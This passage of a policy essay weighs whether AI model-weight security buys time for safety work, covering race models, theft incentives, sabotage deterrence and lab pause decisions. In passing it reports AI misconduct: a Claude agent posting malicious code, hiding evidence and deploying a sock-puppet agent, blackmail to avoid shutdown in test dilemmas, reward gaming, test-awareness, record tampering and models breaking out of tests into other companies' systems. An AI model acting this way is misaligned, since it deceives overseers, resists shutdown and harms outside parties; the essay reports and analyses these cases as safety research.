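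A stolen model also keeps any bad values it has. If it has a harmful goal that the lab hasn't noticed, the thief gets a model with that goal but not the lab's monitoring, which might have revealed it.

A lab can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of model files that might be stolen. Anthropic has studied a way to confine dual-use knowledge, which can be used for good or harm, to separate modules that developers can switch on or off. This would help if the stolen copy lacked those modules, but a thief who took the complete file could presumably switch them on.

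Alignment research that makes a model honest with whoever is using it still helps somewhat if the model is stolen, because the thief has a reason to keep it honest. Work on monitoring and access mostly protects the lab's own copy, so it depends on security to prevent anyone else from getting one.

### Whether anything else matters if the model leaks

The claim that almost nothing else matters if the leading lab can't keep its critical models from careless people applies best when the safety tax is high. One objection is that if the tax is low enough, careful developers could compete with careless ones. Some stolen models would escape human control, but careful developers would have well-aligned AIs and most of the chips. If they started with 90% of the world's AI resources and grew as fast as everyone else, they would keep 90%.

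The objection depends heavily on how much safety work slows developers down. Suppose careful developers start with 90% of the resources and double them every year, while careless developers and their AIs skip the safety work and double theirs every six months. After three years, the careful developers' share has fallen to about 53%. The objection also assumes that attack isn't much easier than defence. A rogue AI with a tenth of the resources might be able to release an engineered virus that those with the other nine tenths couldn't stop. The objection is therefore fairly good if alignment slows developers only a little and the main fear is a gradual loss of power, but weak if the main fear is a single catastrophic attack.

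Another objection is that unsolved alignment is enough for disaster by itself. A lab could stop every theft and then lose control of its own model, so security can't be all that matters. If a good outcome requires both avoiding a disastrous theft and aligning the leader's model, and the two are independent, its probability is

chance of avoiding a disastrous theft × chance of aligning the leader's model

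Suppose the leader has a 20% chance of avoiding a disastrous theft and a 50% chance of aligning its model, which gives a 10% chance of a good outcome. Better security that raises the chance of avoiding theft to 60% would triple the chance of a good outcome to 30%, while alignment research that raises the chance of aligning the model to 90% would increase it only to 18%. But if the leader starts with a 60% chance of avoiding theft and a 10% chance of aligning its model, the chance of a good outcome is 6%. Raising the chance of avoiding theft to 90% would then increase it to 9%, while raising the chance of alignment to 30% would increase it to 18%.

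The claim that only security matters is right if a disastrous theft is certain, because the product is then zero whatever alignment researchers do. Likewise, security work makes no difference if alignment is certain to fail. The formula slightly understates the value of alignment research, which can also make a theft less disastrous if the model's values survive. The objection still refutes the claim that only security matters, but it doesn't show that security should rank low.

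### Evidence on how hard alignment is

In the Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks on AI safety in Toronto, Christiano warned in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions that matter, and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Christiano puts the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

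Part of the diagnosis is technical. Training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and they are learning to game the scoring. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that, in a safety test run by AISI, posted malicious code on GitHub, a public site where programmers share software, and ran into a person who maintained the software there. The agent then hid the evidence and set up a second agent that posed as a user of the product to argue that the request was reasonable. The incident shows that a recent model could deceive someone outside the test to complete its task, but not how often models do this.

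In the interview with Patel, Christiano expected better grading, along with fixes for models that game their rewards, to help for the next few generations of models. For superintelligence, Christiano thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people keep control, though several together might do better. These odds are one expert's judgement, which Christiano cannot test in advance. The hope is that AI systems will work out the rest during the intelligence explosion.

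Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, makes a similar assessment. In a September 2026 post that Smith (2026) quotes in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Hubinger wrote that the company was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

The best evidence that alignment takes few resources comes from work on failures that researchers already know about. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude in fictional dilemmas, including some where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas, which cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also included admirable reasons for the good behaviour cut it to about 3%, and a larger set of these cut it to about 1%.

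A different kind of training worked as well with three million tokens, one twenty-eighth of the data in that larger set. The researchers had Claude advise users who faced ethical dilemmas, without putting Claude in one itself. Training a frontier model takes trillions of tokens, so the safety tax on this fix was tiny once somebody had found it.

But training on dilemmas like the ones in the test lowered Claude's failure rate on the test without improving its behaviour in separate automated audits. A hurried developer could mistake the lower failure rate for success. Training on the advice data did improve Claude's behaviour in the audits, which is some reason for optimism. The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both from 2025, so they can't show that the method would work on a model much more capable than the people training it.

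Fixing the failures on known tests also left other problems. In a follow-up, Anthropic searched a wider range of simulated workplaces and found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team was less optimistic than the May experiments might suggest. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training often carries over poorly to new situations, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that some methods carry over and others don't, but it suggests that Anthropic hasn't turned the good results into a reliable method. The remark summarises the team's experience, though, and gives no failure rate.

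Developers are also losing some of their ability to check whether their models are aligned. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what it does write may reveal less. In another of the Toronto lectures, which Gibbs (2026) covered in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano said that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that alignment takes few resources. A lab could believe it was in the bottom row of the table when it was in the top one.

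### Whether AI can do the research in time

If AI systems could do most alignment research, a lab with a lead of months might have time to solve a problem that would take people years. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, tested part of this idea. They built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave each one a single failure, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), to fix in a smaller model. Each researcher searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and used the scores to improve the method.

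This worked for all ten failures in the study. The best methods also worked on a test the automated researchers hadn't used, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The study compared the automated researchers with 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Anthropic reports that on deception the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for the humans. Starting from the humans' ideas didn't improve the automated researchers' results.

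The comparison somewhat favored the AI systems, which could run many experiments against a clear score. It's still strong evidence that AI can quickly find cheap fixes for failures that researchers can measure. Chen and colleagues chose such failures deliberately and left out problems where people can't easily tell whether an answer is right, such as how to supervise an AI that knows more than its supervisor. On the technical view, those problems matter most.

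*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research on such problems could convince a lab that a dangerously misaligned AI is safe, even if none of the AI researchers is trying to sabotage the work. Mistakes that people fail to catch would be enough. People can miss flaws in an AI's work even on a fairly simple task. In one automated run at another organisation, a researcher who knew the task well missed that an AI worker had spent some of its time gaming the score.

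A leading lab with many automated researchers might do years of work on measurable failures in a few months, and a theft during those months would be especially damaging. The harder problems still need people to check the answers, so a lab that produces a hundred proposed solutions a day but can properly check only two a week may need many years to solve them.

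## Whether better security would slow or speed the race

Stopping theft gives a careful leader more time only if everyone keeps developing AI at the same speed. Companies and governments decide how fast to go partly by what they expect to gain from coming first. If they expect to gain more when rivals can't easily steal the model, better security could make everyone hurry, which would use up some of the extra time.

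### How theft changes the reward for winning

Jordan argues this by imagining two extreme worlds. In one, anyone can steal any model, and AGI would arrive only if some rich group paid for it as philanthropy because it thought everybody should have it. In the other, theft is impossible and the first company or country to build AGI could dominate the rest, so the incentive to invest and race is huge. Each improvement in security moves the real world a little towards the second extreme.

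The same reasoning applies to two rival states. Theft makes winning less valuable, because the winner soon has to share, and it makes losing less bad, because the loser soon gets a copy. Suppose that being the only country with AGI is worth 100, sharing it is worth 50 to each country, and going without is worth 0. If the loser steals the model with probability q, the winner can expect 100 × (1 − q) + 50 × q and the loser 50 × q. The difference is each country's stake in coming first:

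stake = 100 × (1 − q)

| Chance that theft succeeds | Winner expects | Loser expects | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 20% | 90 | 10 | 80 |

Security that cuts the chance of theft from 80% to 20% therefore quadruples the stake. The value of sharing cancels out, so the stakes would be the same if two holders quarrelled and got only 10 each. How bad losing is matters much more. If a government values going without AGI at −100, the stakes double to 40 and 160. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that officials who can't bear to fall behind might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of an AI.

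If American labs improve their security first, and cut China's chance of stealing a model to 20% while the United States still has an 80% chance of stealing a Chinese one, the stake rises from 20 to 50 for both countries. Better American security would then give China a stronger reason to race too.

A bigger stake speeds up the race only if extra effort can raise the chance of winning. Suppose a programme that costs 5 would raise a country's chance of coming first by ten percentage points. With a stake of 20, the programme is worth 2, so the country skips it, but with a stake of 80 it is worth 8, so the country funds it. A lab that already buys every chip it can get has less room to respond to a bigger stake.

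Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much the prize could matter. In the model, three labs choose how much computing power to use to make AI more capable, from when AI automates programming until it surpasses the best scientists. Going faster improves a lab's odds of winning the market but makes a catastrophe that would ruin all three more likely. In the main example, the labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. If arriving early didn't help a lab win the prize, they would take 55 months even without a rule, with a 12% chance of catastrophe.

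Gan doesn't model theft, but if theft had an even chance of splitting the prize equally, arriving early would matter half as much. For that case, Gan's results are 29 months and a 49% chance of catastrophe. This is the best quantitative support for the worry that better security would speed the race, though the inputs are illustrative. Gan set the strength of the competition so that the labs would put half their computing power into research. This assumes a fast race and doesn't test what causes the real one. The theft calculation also leaves out any danger from the thief's copy.

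Gan also finds that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all immediately published every discovery about capabilities, because no lab could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research added. Theft is a poor substitute for publication, because a thief gets the model late, may get only part of what it needs, and keeps its own discoveries secret.

### Whether companies and states respond to the risk of theft

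Jordan noticed that the argument seems to imply that nobody should want to pay for AGI, because state hackers could probably steal a model from any of the leading labs. Yet OpenAI raised $40 billion in one funding round with the explicit goal of building AGI, and Jordan does not resolve the discrepancy.

Investors probably fund AI labs despite the risk of state theft because they expect to make their money from customers. A foreign intelligence service that stole a model would keep quiet about it and would struggle to sell it to those customers, so the theft would cost the company little. Investors may also think theft is unlikely, or not have thought about it. In any of these cases, the risk of state theft isn't holding back much investment now, and reducing it wouldn't bring in much more.

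Governments might respond more, since they care about who else has the model. But they respond to how likely they think theft is, so if a lab quietly became very hard to break into, a rival government wouldn't change its plans until its spies started to fail.

The numerical example also assumes that the race ends when somebody wins. In practice, a country can use a stolen model to help build the next one. Suppose a lab with weak security builds a model that makes AI research ten times faster, and China steals it immediately. The American government then locks down the lab. The next model will be hard to steal, so both countries have much to gain from building it first, and they start almost level. Bad security followed by good security may produce a worse race than either alone. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, China's theft of a model intensifies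 the rivalry, though the scenario only illustrates how this could happen.

Two rivals with the same AI might also keep racing because each could gain so much from a better one. A country with thousands of nuclear weapons gains little from a few more, but a country that stops improving its AI could fall far behind a rival that continues.

Whether evenly matched rivals stop racing depends partly on how dangerous they think the technology is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. The further the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, the more likely a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is high, only restraint is stable, and in between the firms could settle into either. So if both firms think the danger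 is high, a theft that lets one catch up with the other could lead them to slow down, but only if each can see what the other is doing. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the danger is high, firms want to stop only if their rivals stop, and that poor monitoring turns this into a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that the other will give up first.

### Narrow and uncertain leads

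Theft can also speed up a race by making the leader less sure of staying ahead. Suppose a leading country has an AI that automates most AI research and needs two more steps, of about four months each, to reach superintelligence. A rival steals the model but has only a fifth of the leader's computing power, so each step would take it 20 months. The leader would finish 32 months earlier, so it would have plenty of time to be careful.

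But neither country knows these numbers. Suppose the leader thinks each of its own steps could take two to eight months, and each of the rival's five to 80. In the leader's worst case, it needs 16 months and the rival needs ten. The leader can't rule out losing, so it hurries. The rival, which knows even less about the leader's progress, can see a chance of winning and hurries too.

If the theft had failed, the rival would first have needed 12 to 24 months to build a similar model. The leader could then count on at least 22 months, when it expects to need only eight at full speed. It could give more than half its computing power to safety work and would have longer to negotiate an agreement that both sides could check. Adding up worst cases like this somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty, but a government that feared for its survival might plan the same way.

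Theft also has a calming effect, because a country that can copy its rival's best model knows how good that model is. A country that can't might think there is a 30% chance that its rival is far ahead, and speed up to be safe. The rival would notice and speed up as well. Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest abilities for a while, since a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone reacts.

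But labs can guard a model's weights without hiding what it can do. They could publish test results or let a rival's inspectors use the model under supervision, though they would find it hard to prove that the model shown was their best.

There is limited experimental evidence on how people behave when they fall behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a game in which paired players chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but could lose them their winnings. Players tended to choose the unsafe option more often when they were behind and less often when they were ahead. They also tended to copy an opponent's unsafe choices. The effect of position fits the idea that a secure leader can relax, but it was statistically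 fragile, and the researchers looked for it only after their planned hypotheses had failed. People playing a short game also have much less to lose than a government.

### A formal model of a close race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) provides the classic model of why close races are dangerous. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity between the teams ranges from 0, where they don't mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster.

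Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). These are equal when

s = Δ / e

The leader can be this careful, up to a maximum of 1, before the second team has a reason to overtake it. With an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 40% for a lead of 0.6 and 70% for a lead of 0.3.

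Theft can affect both parts of this fraction. If the second team steals the leader's models during the race, the lead Δ shrinks and the race gets more dangerous. If the second team expects to steal the finished AI, losing matters less to it, which works roughly like lower enmity and makes the race safer. Halving both the lead and the enmity would leave the leader's safety at 0.6. So the worry that security encourages racing is mainly about theft of the final model, while the worry about close races is about theft of earlier ones. Under these assumptions, the race is safest when nobody can steal the leader's earlier models and the rival still expects a share of the final benefits. A treaty could provide that share more reliably than theft could.

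In the model, information can also make disaster more likely. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, there is no chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows everything, because teams that discover they are close cut corners. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), shows that the rise from 33% to 42% depends on tiny leads deciding the race. If luck also matters, sharing information is often safer than secrecy, because rivals who find they are far apart compete less.

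Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't fit theft very well. It assumes that teams' capabilities never change, whereas a theft changes them mid-race. A thief also knows more about its victim than the victim knows about the thief, and none of the model's three information cases covers that. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so the model leaves out the danger from a stolen copy. In Emery, Park and Trager's model, the loser's AI can cause harm too, which makes the race riskier, partly because teams that are behind take less care.

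### Leaks that cut company profits

Some people who worry about AI would welcome leaks because leaks make AI companies less profitable. If anyone can copy a model, the company that built it can't charge much for it, so investors put less into the next one and development slows. On this view, the slowdown could matter more than keeping others from getting the model, especially if the original company and everyone else likely to get it would push ahead as fast as possible anyway.

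The argument that leaks deter investment holds only if customers can use the leaked model. A rival company or an activist might make the model widely available, but a state that steals it for its own research doesn't. Suppose a company expects to earn $10 billion from a model, and there is a 5% chance of a public leak that would halve this. That risk lowers expected earnings by $250 million, or 2.5%, which probably wouldn't deter an investor. Open-weight models already limit what companies can charge, and investment has continued.

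A government that wanted less investment in AI could tax large training runs, which, unlike leaks, wouldn't give terrorists a model. It could also make companies share their research, as Kokotajlo and colleagues propose in *AI 2040: Plan A*. Under that plan, the United States and China would agree to slow down, publish how they train their best models and let other companies catch up. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a July 2026 post, acknowledges that this would wipe out enormously valuable company secrets and much of America's lead over China. Like leaks, Plan A would reduce the reward for racing, but it would also limit how countries could use the shared research and let each check that the other was complying.

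### A rival that depends on leaks

As long as a rival advances mainly by copying, the leader can slow down without being overtaken. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an August 2026 interview, Kokotajlo says that Chinese progress relies largely on American progress, so slowing America would slow China too. He therefore wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

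How much the leader can slow down depends on how fast the rival could go alone. Suppose two countries start level, and a dangerous model is 12 months away at the leader's full speed. The rival moves at 40% of that speed by itself, so it would need 30 months.

If the rival can steal everything, the leader should slow to the rival's pace. Both then reach the dangerous model after 30 months, and the leader has had 18 extra months for safety work on weaker models. If the rival can't steal anything, the leader can go at full speed, reach the dangerous model after 12 months and stop there for 18 months until the rival reaches it too.

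The leader gets the same 18 months in both cases, so it really does give up almost nothing by slowing down when security is bad. But a leader with good security can use the time later, to study the dangerous model and do safety research with it, while a leader with bad security has to use it before knowing what problems that model will have. The early slowdown is still safer if the leader doubts that it would really stop once it had the better model.

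The early slowdown also requires every leading American lab to take part, because China could copy whichever lab kept going. Chinese labs do some original work, which may be why Kokotajlo says only that their progress "largely" depends on America's. If the 40% in the example were 80%, the rival would need only 15 months and the leader would gain three months.

### A rival that answers with sabotage

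A state that can't steal a model might try to stop its rival from building or using it. Hendrycks and colleagues think superpowers will do this whenever a rival seems close to dominance. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Spies would first find out about the project, then covertly spoil its training data or weights. If that failed, the state could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centres' power and cooling, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat alone to deter most attempts to race for superintelligence.

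A believable threat by rivals to disable the winner's project reduces the reward for a secure lead. With a 20% chance of theft, the stake in coming first was 80. If rivals also have a 50% chance of disabling the project, which would leave both countries with nothing, the stake falls to 40.

Hendrycks and colleagues also oppose trying to make labs secure against a superpower. They think this would take years, drive away the Chinese researchers American labs depend on, and make escalation more likely. For example, if a state that fails to steal a model has a 10% chance of attacking the project instead, cutting the chance of theft from 80% to 20% would raise the chance of an attack from 2% to 8%.

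Strong lab security stops tampering as well as theft, so it removes a rival's quieter ways of stopping a project before the more violent ones. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on threats to use missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly concludes that deterrence is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and is able to sabotage it. Its precedents include the cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, but neither target had nuclear weapons at the time, so they are weak evidence of whether China would bomb an American data centre.

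Poor security might also lead to war. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes war games in which players took the roles of states and companies. Stealing weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common moves in every game. The paper lists failure to prevent such theft among the most likely triggers of a major war late in the race. The results of war games depend on the rules and the players, but these suggest that a government might react as badly to theft as to being shut out.

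A leader with good security could try to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how the United States could credibly commit not to use a decisive advantage to trample other countries. It finds that reassurance is hard if those countries are already sure the United States would trample them, but more promising if they are uncertain, because it might then be enough to avert a preventive attack.

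Hendrycks and colleagues would settle for security that stops well-funded terrorists from stealing a model and employees from leaking one on principle. This barely changes a superpower's chance of stealing a model, so it gives the superpower little new reason to race or attack. But it gives up on a secure lead over China, and a lab may find it hard to stop at that level, because many defences against terrorists also hinder spies.

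## Whether a leader would use a secure lead for safety

If nobody steals the leading lab's best model, the lab keeps its lead, but it still has to decide what to do with it. It could stop improving its models for a few months and work on making them safe. It could also use those months to get further ahead, and then the security has bought no safety work at all. The extra time for safety that security buys is roughly

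lead × rise in the chance of keeping it × share of it spent on safety

Suppose a lab has a nine-month lead, and better security would raise its chance of keeping that lead from 20% to 60%. If the lab would spend two thirds of the lead on safety, the better security adds 2.4 months of safety work on average. If it would spend 5%, the better security adds about five days.

Security keeps the model away from terrorists and careless developers even at a lab that would use only 5% of its lead for safety. But the argument that security gives a lab time to work on safety depends on how a few executives and officials would behave.

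### Plans for different amounts of political will

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts possible futures by how much the people in charge are willing to do about misaligned AI.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, in close international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
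| D | A small team inside a company, with little support | Almost none |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

One researcher, Greenblatt, estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The extra time under Plan A explains only part of the difference, because governments that agreed to wait ten years would probably be careful in other ways too. Greenblatt thinks people should mostly work on improving Plans C and D, where much depends on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

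Plan A needs long-lasting security. If thieves had a 10% chance of success each year, the chance of at least one theft would be 65% over ten years, compared with 5% over six months. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a ten-year slowdown, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The slowdown could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The labs would then have to guard their models for just as long, though a stolen model would be less useful if the governments also controlled the large data centres.

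Under Plan B, security protects the American lead from other states, but it can't create a lead of one to three years. The lead over Chinese labs has averaged seven months since 2023, so the government would also have to slow China down, for example with tighter chip controls. The government could help with security too, by vetting staff and imposing the same restrictions on every American lab.

Under Plan C, a single theft could erase the company's entire lead. But its closest rival may be another American lab that doesn't need to steal anything. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were less than three months apart on Epoch AI's index in May 2026. If one of them stopped for nine months, its American competitors would overtake it before the pause ended, even if it kept Chinese spies out. The plan works much better if the leader's unreleased models are further ahead than its public ones,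 or if the other labs also slow down.

Security adds the least time for safety work under Plan D, because the company's leaders use the lead for something else. *Ten people on the inside* argues that ten thoughtful employees could still reduce the risk substantially on a minimal budget. It recommends that outsiders, who would far outnumber them, do research that such a team could use. Strict security could hinder that research if it kept the outsiders from working with the company's newest models.

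### How a careful company would spend its months

The most detailed plan for a responsible leader assumes a company that is one to twelve months ahead and willing to slow down for several of those months. The company still leans somewhat towards pressing on, and it accepts a lot of risk because it has so little time.

The company keeps improving its models until they are capable enough, in principle, to take over both AI research and safety research, and then it pauses. The models only need to have the ability, since the company may not yet trust them to do the work. Waiting this long makes each month of the pause more useful, because AI can do more of the safety work and researchers can study the kind of model they are actually worried about. But the company has to use very capable models before it knows whether they are working against it, and has to rely on monitoring and restrictions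 to keep them in check. If those safeguards seem likely to fail before the models reach that level, the company should pause sooner. A leader with an unusually long lead, or one whose rival depends on leaks, would also have room to slow down early.

During the pause, the company stops making its models generally more capable and tries to make them trustworthy. Its researchers build models with known faults, such as a habit of deceiving people, and check whether their methods detect and remove the faults. They also test the models on problems where it's hard to tell a good answer from a persuasive one. They might give a model only what people knew in 2005 and see whether its ideas about strategy look sensible in hindsight, or test whether it can rediscover unpublished safety research. The company also uses some of its AI labour to gain more time, by developing ways to verify an international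 agreement or demonstrating the dangers to governments.

How much safety work fits into the pause depends on how much AI speeds it up. One of the people behind the plan thinks AI would probably be speeding up AI research by a factor of 5 to 100 at this point. Safety research would speed up less because its results are harder to check. One estimate in the plan, made for a slightly earlier stage, takes the speed-up in AI research to the power of 0.6 to get the speed-up in safety research, which here gives a factor of 2.6 to 16. A five-month pause would then fit about 1 to 6.5 years of safety work at the old pace. The upper figure is probably too high, since the same people expect safety work to fall further behind as AI research gets faster.

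At the end of the pause, the company hands over to its AI systems, which then do nearly all the work of building their successors and make the strategic decisions. The company should still have some of its lead left at that point, because the AI systems also need time to make the next generation safe. If a careless competitor is about to overtake them, they face the same pressure to cut corners that the company faced. So each extra month of pause makes the handover safer but leaves less time after it. The company has reason to pause for longer if its models show signs of deception, and for less time if a rival is getting closer.

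A company that follows this plan would also need protection against tampering, because a spy who planted a hidden loyalty in the models before the handover could influence everything those models later built. The plan suggests SL5 protection against sabotage as one defence, and notes that training a new model on an old one's outputs seems to remove many such hidden instructions.

The plan predicts that no one will follow it and that something "much less reasonable" will happen. According to the plan, companies will probably make their models more capable too quickly, then put off the handover because people like to stay involved. The handover would then happen without anyone deciding on it, as the research became too fast for people to follow. The plan also discusses a leader that stops, lets itself be overtaken and gives its safety methods to whoever wins. According to the plan, this might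 look obviously right in hindsight, but chief executives would never allow it.

### The claim that every likely leader will race

Some people who worry about AI go further and think that every company or government likely to build very capable AI will just scale up about as fast as it can. In that case, the leader would use almost none of its lead for safety. A theft would still be bad, because every additional developer is another chance for something to go wrong, but preventing it wouldn't change the odds much. People can hold this view and still support work on protecting model weights.

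A comment quoted in the debate over *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* makes a related argument that it doesn't matter whether the leader is careful. If a smart enough AI can solve alignment, any leader will use it for that, since even a bad one doesn't want to lose control. If alignment is too hard for such an AI, any leader will fail.

This leaves out the case where alignment is possible but takes several extra months. A careful leader might then succeed where a hurried one fails. The hurried leader also wants to stay in control, but it may convince itself that it already is, particularly if a rival is close and the evidence is ambiguous.

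One answer to the pessimists is to try to get a careful company into the lead. Holden Karnofsky's *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* lists successful, careful AI projects and information security among four kinds of work worth doing. Without good security, a careful company may lose its lead before it can use it for safety, but security doesn't help in this way if the company is careless and won't use its lead for safety anyway. Karnofsky acknowledges that the idea of successful, careful AI projects is highly controversial and that many people in the field assume such projects do more harm than good. A company has to race to take the lead, and it will still have the investors and habits it picked up along the way once it gets there.

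AI companies may not be the ones who decide how to use a lead. Some people expect governments to eventually take over AGI development, either openly or by degrees. On that view, the main reason to protect weights now is to give less scrupulous developers less of a head start when that happens. A government could also leave the companies in private hands and order them to slow down. Either step would be easier to justify with a secure lead, since a president who knows that China has the same model is unlikely to order a six-month pause.

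This doesn't have to be likely to matter. Suppose the lab with the nine-month lead would never slow down by choice, but there is a one in five chance that the government makes it spend two thirds of the lead on safety. Better security then adds about two weeks of safety work on average, compared with none if the government never steps in. But a government that took over a lab could just as well tell it to go faster.

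### Delaying a release and slowing development

The record of what companies have done is short, and news reports often fail to distinguish delaying the release of a finished model from slowing the development of the next one. Only slower development reduces a company's lead. A company that delays a release loses sales, but its staff can still use the model for research. The delay also makes theft more attractive, because the best model inside the lab is then further ahead of anything a thief could get elsewhere.

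Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 shows the difference. Staff used it heavily and, as Axios reported, the company was not slowing development broadly.

OpenAI slowed development of a model in the summer of 2026. In July, several of its models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an upcoming model that hadn't been involved in the break-in. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company would delay Astra's release and slow its development until it had the right safeguards.

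OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. It released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement.

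OpenAI seems to have used much of the time for safety. It isolated the systems on which models run code and extended its monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also moved safety and alignment work to the newly secured systems first, while many other projects waited. In a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task, the older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack 56% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running alignment projects, so the improvement isn't all due to the pause.

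OpenAI's two-week slowdown is evidence against the claim that companies always scale as fast as possible. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research, and it slowed down while close competitors were still working. But two weeks is only about 5% of a nine-month lead. The danger was also unusually easy to see, since OpenAI's models had just broken into another company. A lab in the middle of automating its research might have to stop for months because of ambiguous test results, and it would have much more to lose by stopping.

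Anthropic's conduct was less consistent with its statements. In mid-August it maintained that it wouldn't have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It had since resumed most of the training.

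Some of Anthropic's earlier decisions are more encouraging, because no public incident forced them. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was gaming its rewards. In April it stopped all changes to its main training tasks for about a month and found problems with more than 10% of them. The month of rebuilding is closer to what using a lead for safety would involve, since three days of training is a small loss.

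The companies also had selfish reasons to slow down. Both were preparing to go public, and another break-in by one of their models would have been embarrassing. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. If so, employees have some power over how a company uses its lead, but only as long as they stay, and several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had already left.

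In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler called the pauses a good first step. Adler wants slowdowns that others can predict and verify instead of ad hoc decisions, and thinks the companies still lack serious controls to prevent such incidents. Predictability and verification also matter for a secure lead, because rivals and governments can't rely on a pause they learn about after it has ended.

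### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's original safety policy required it to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety measures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The company removed this commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic changed its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) out of concern that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic doesn't commit to following the industry recommendations if others don't. Some further commitments apply only if Anthropic can be confident that other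 relevant developers are doing the same. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

The old promise was weaker than it sounded. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The author accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that its commitments were binding.

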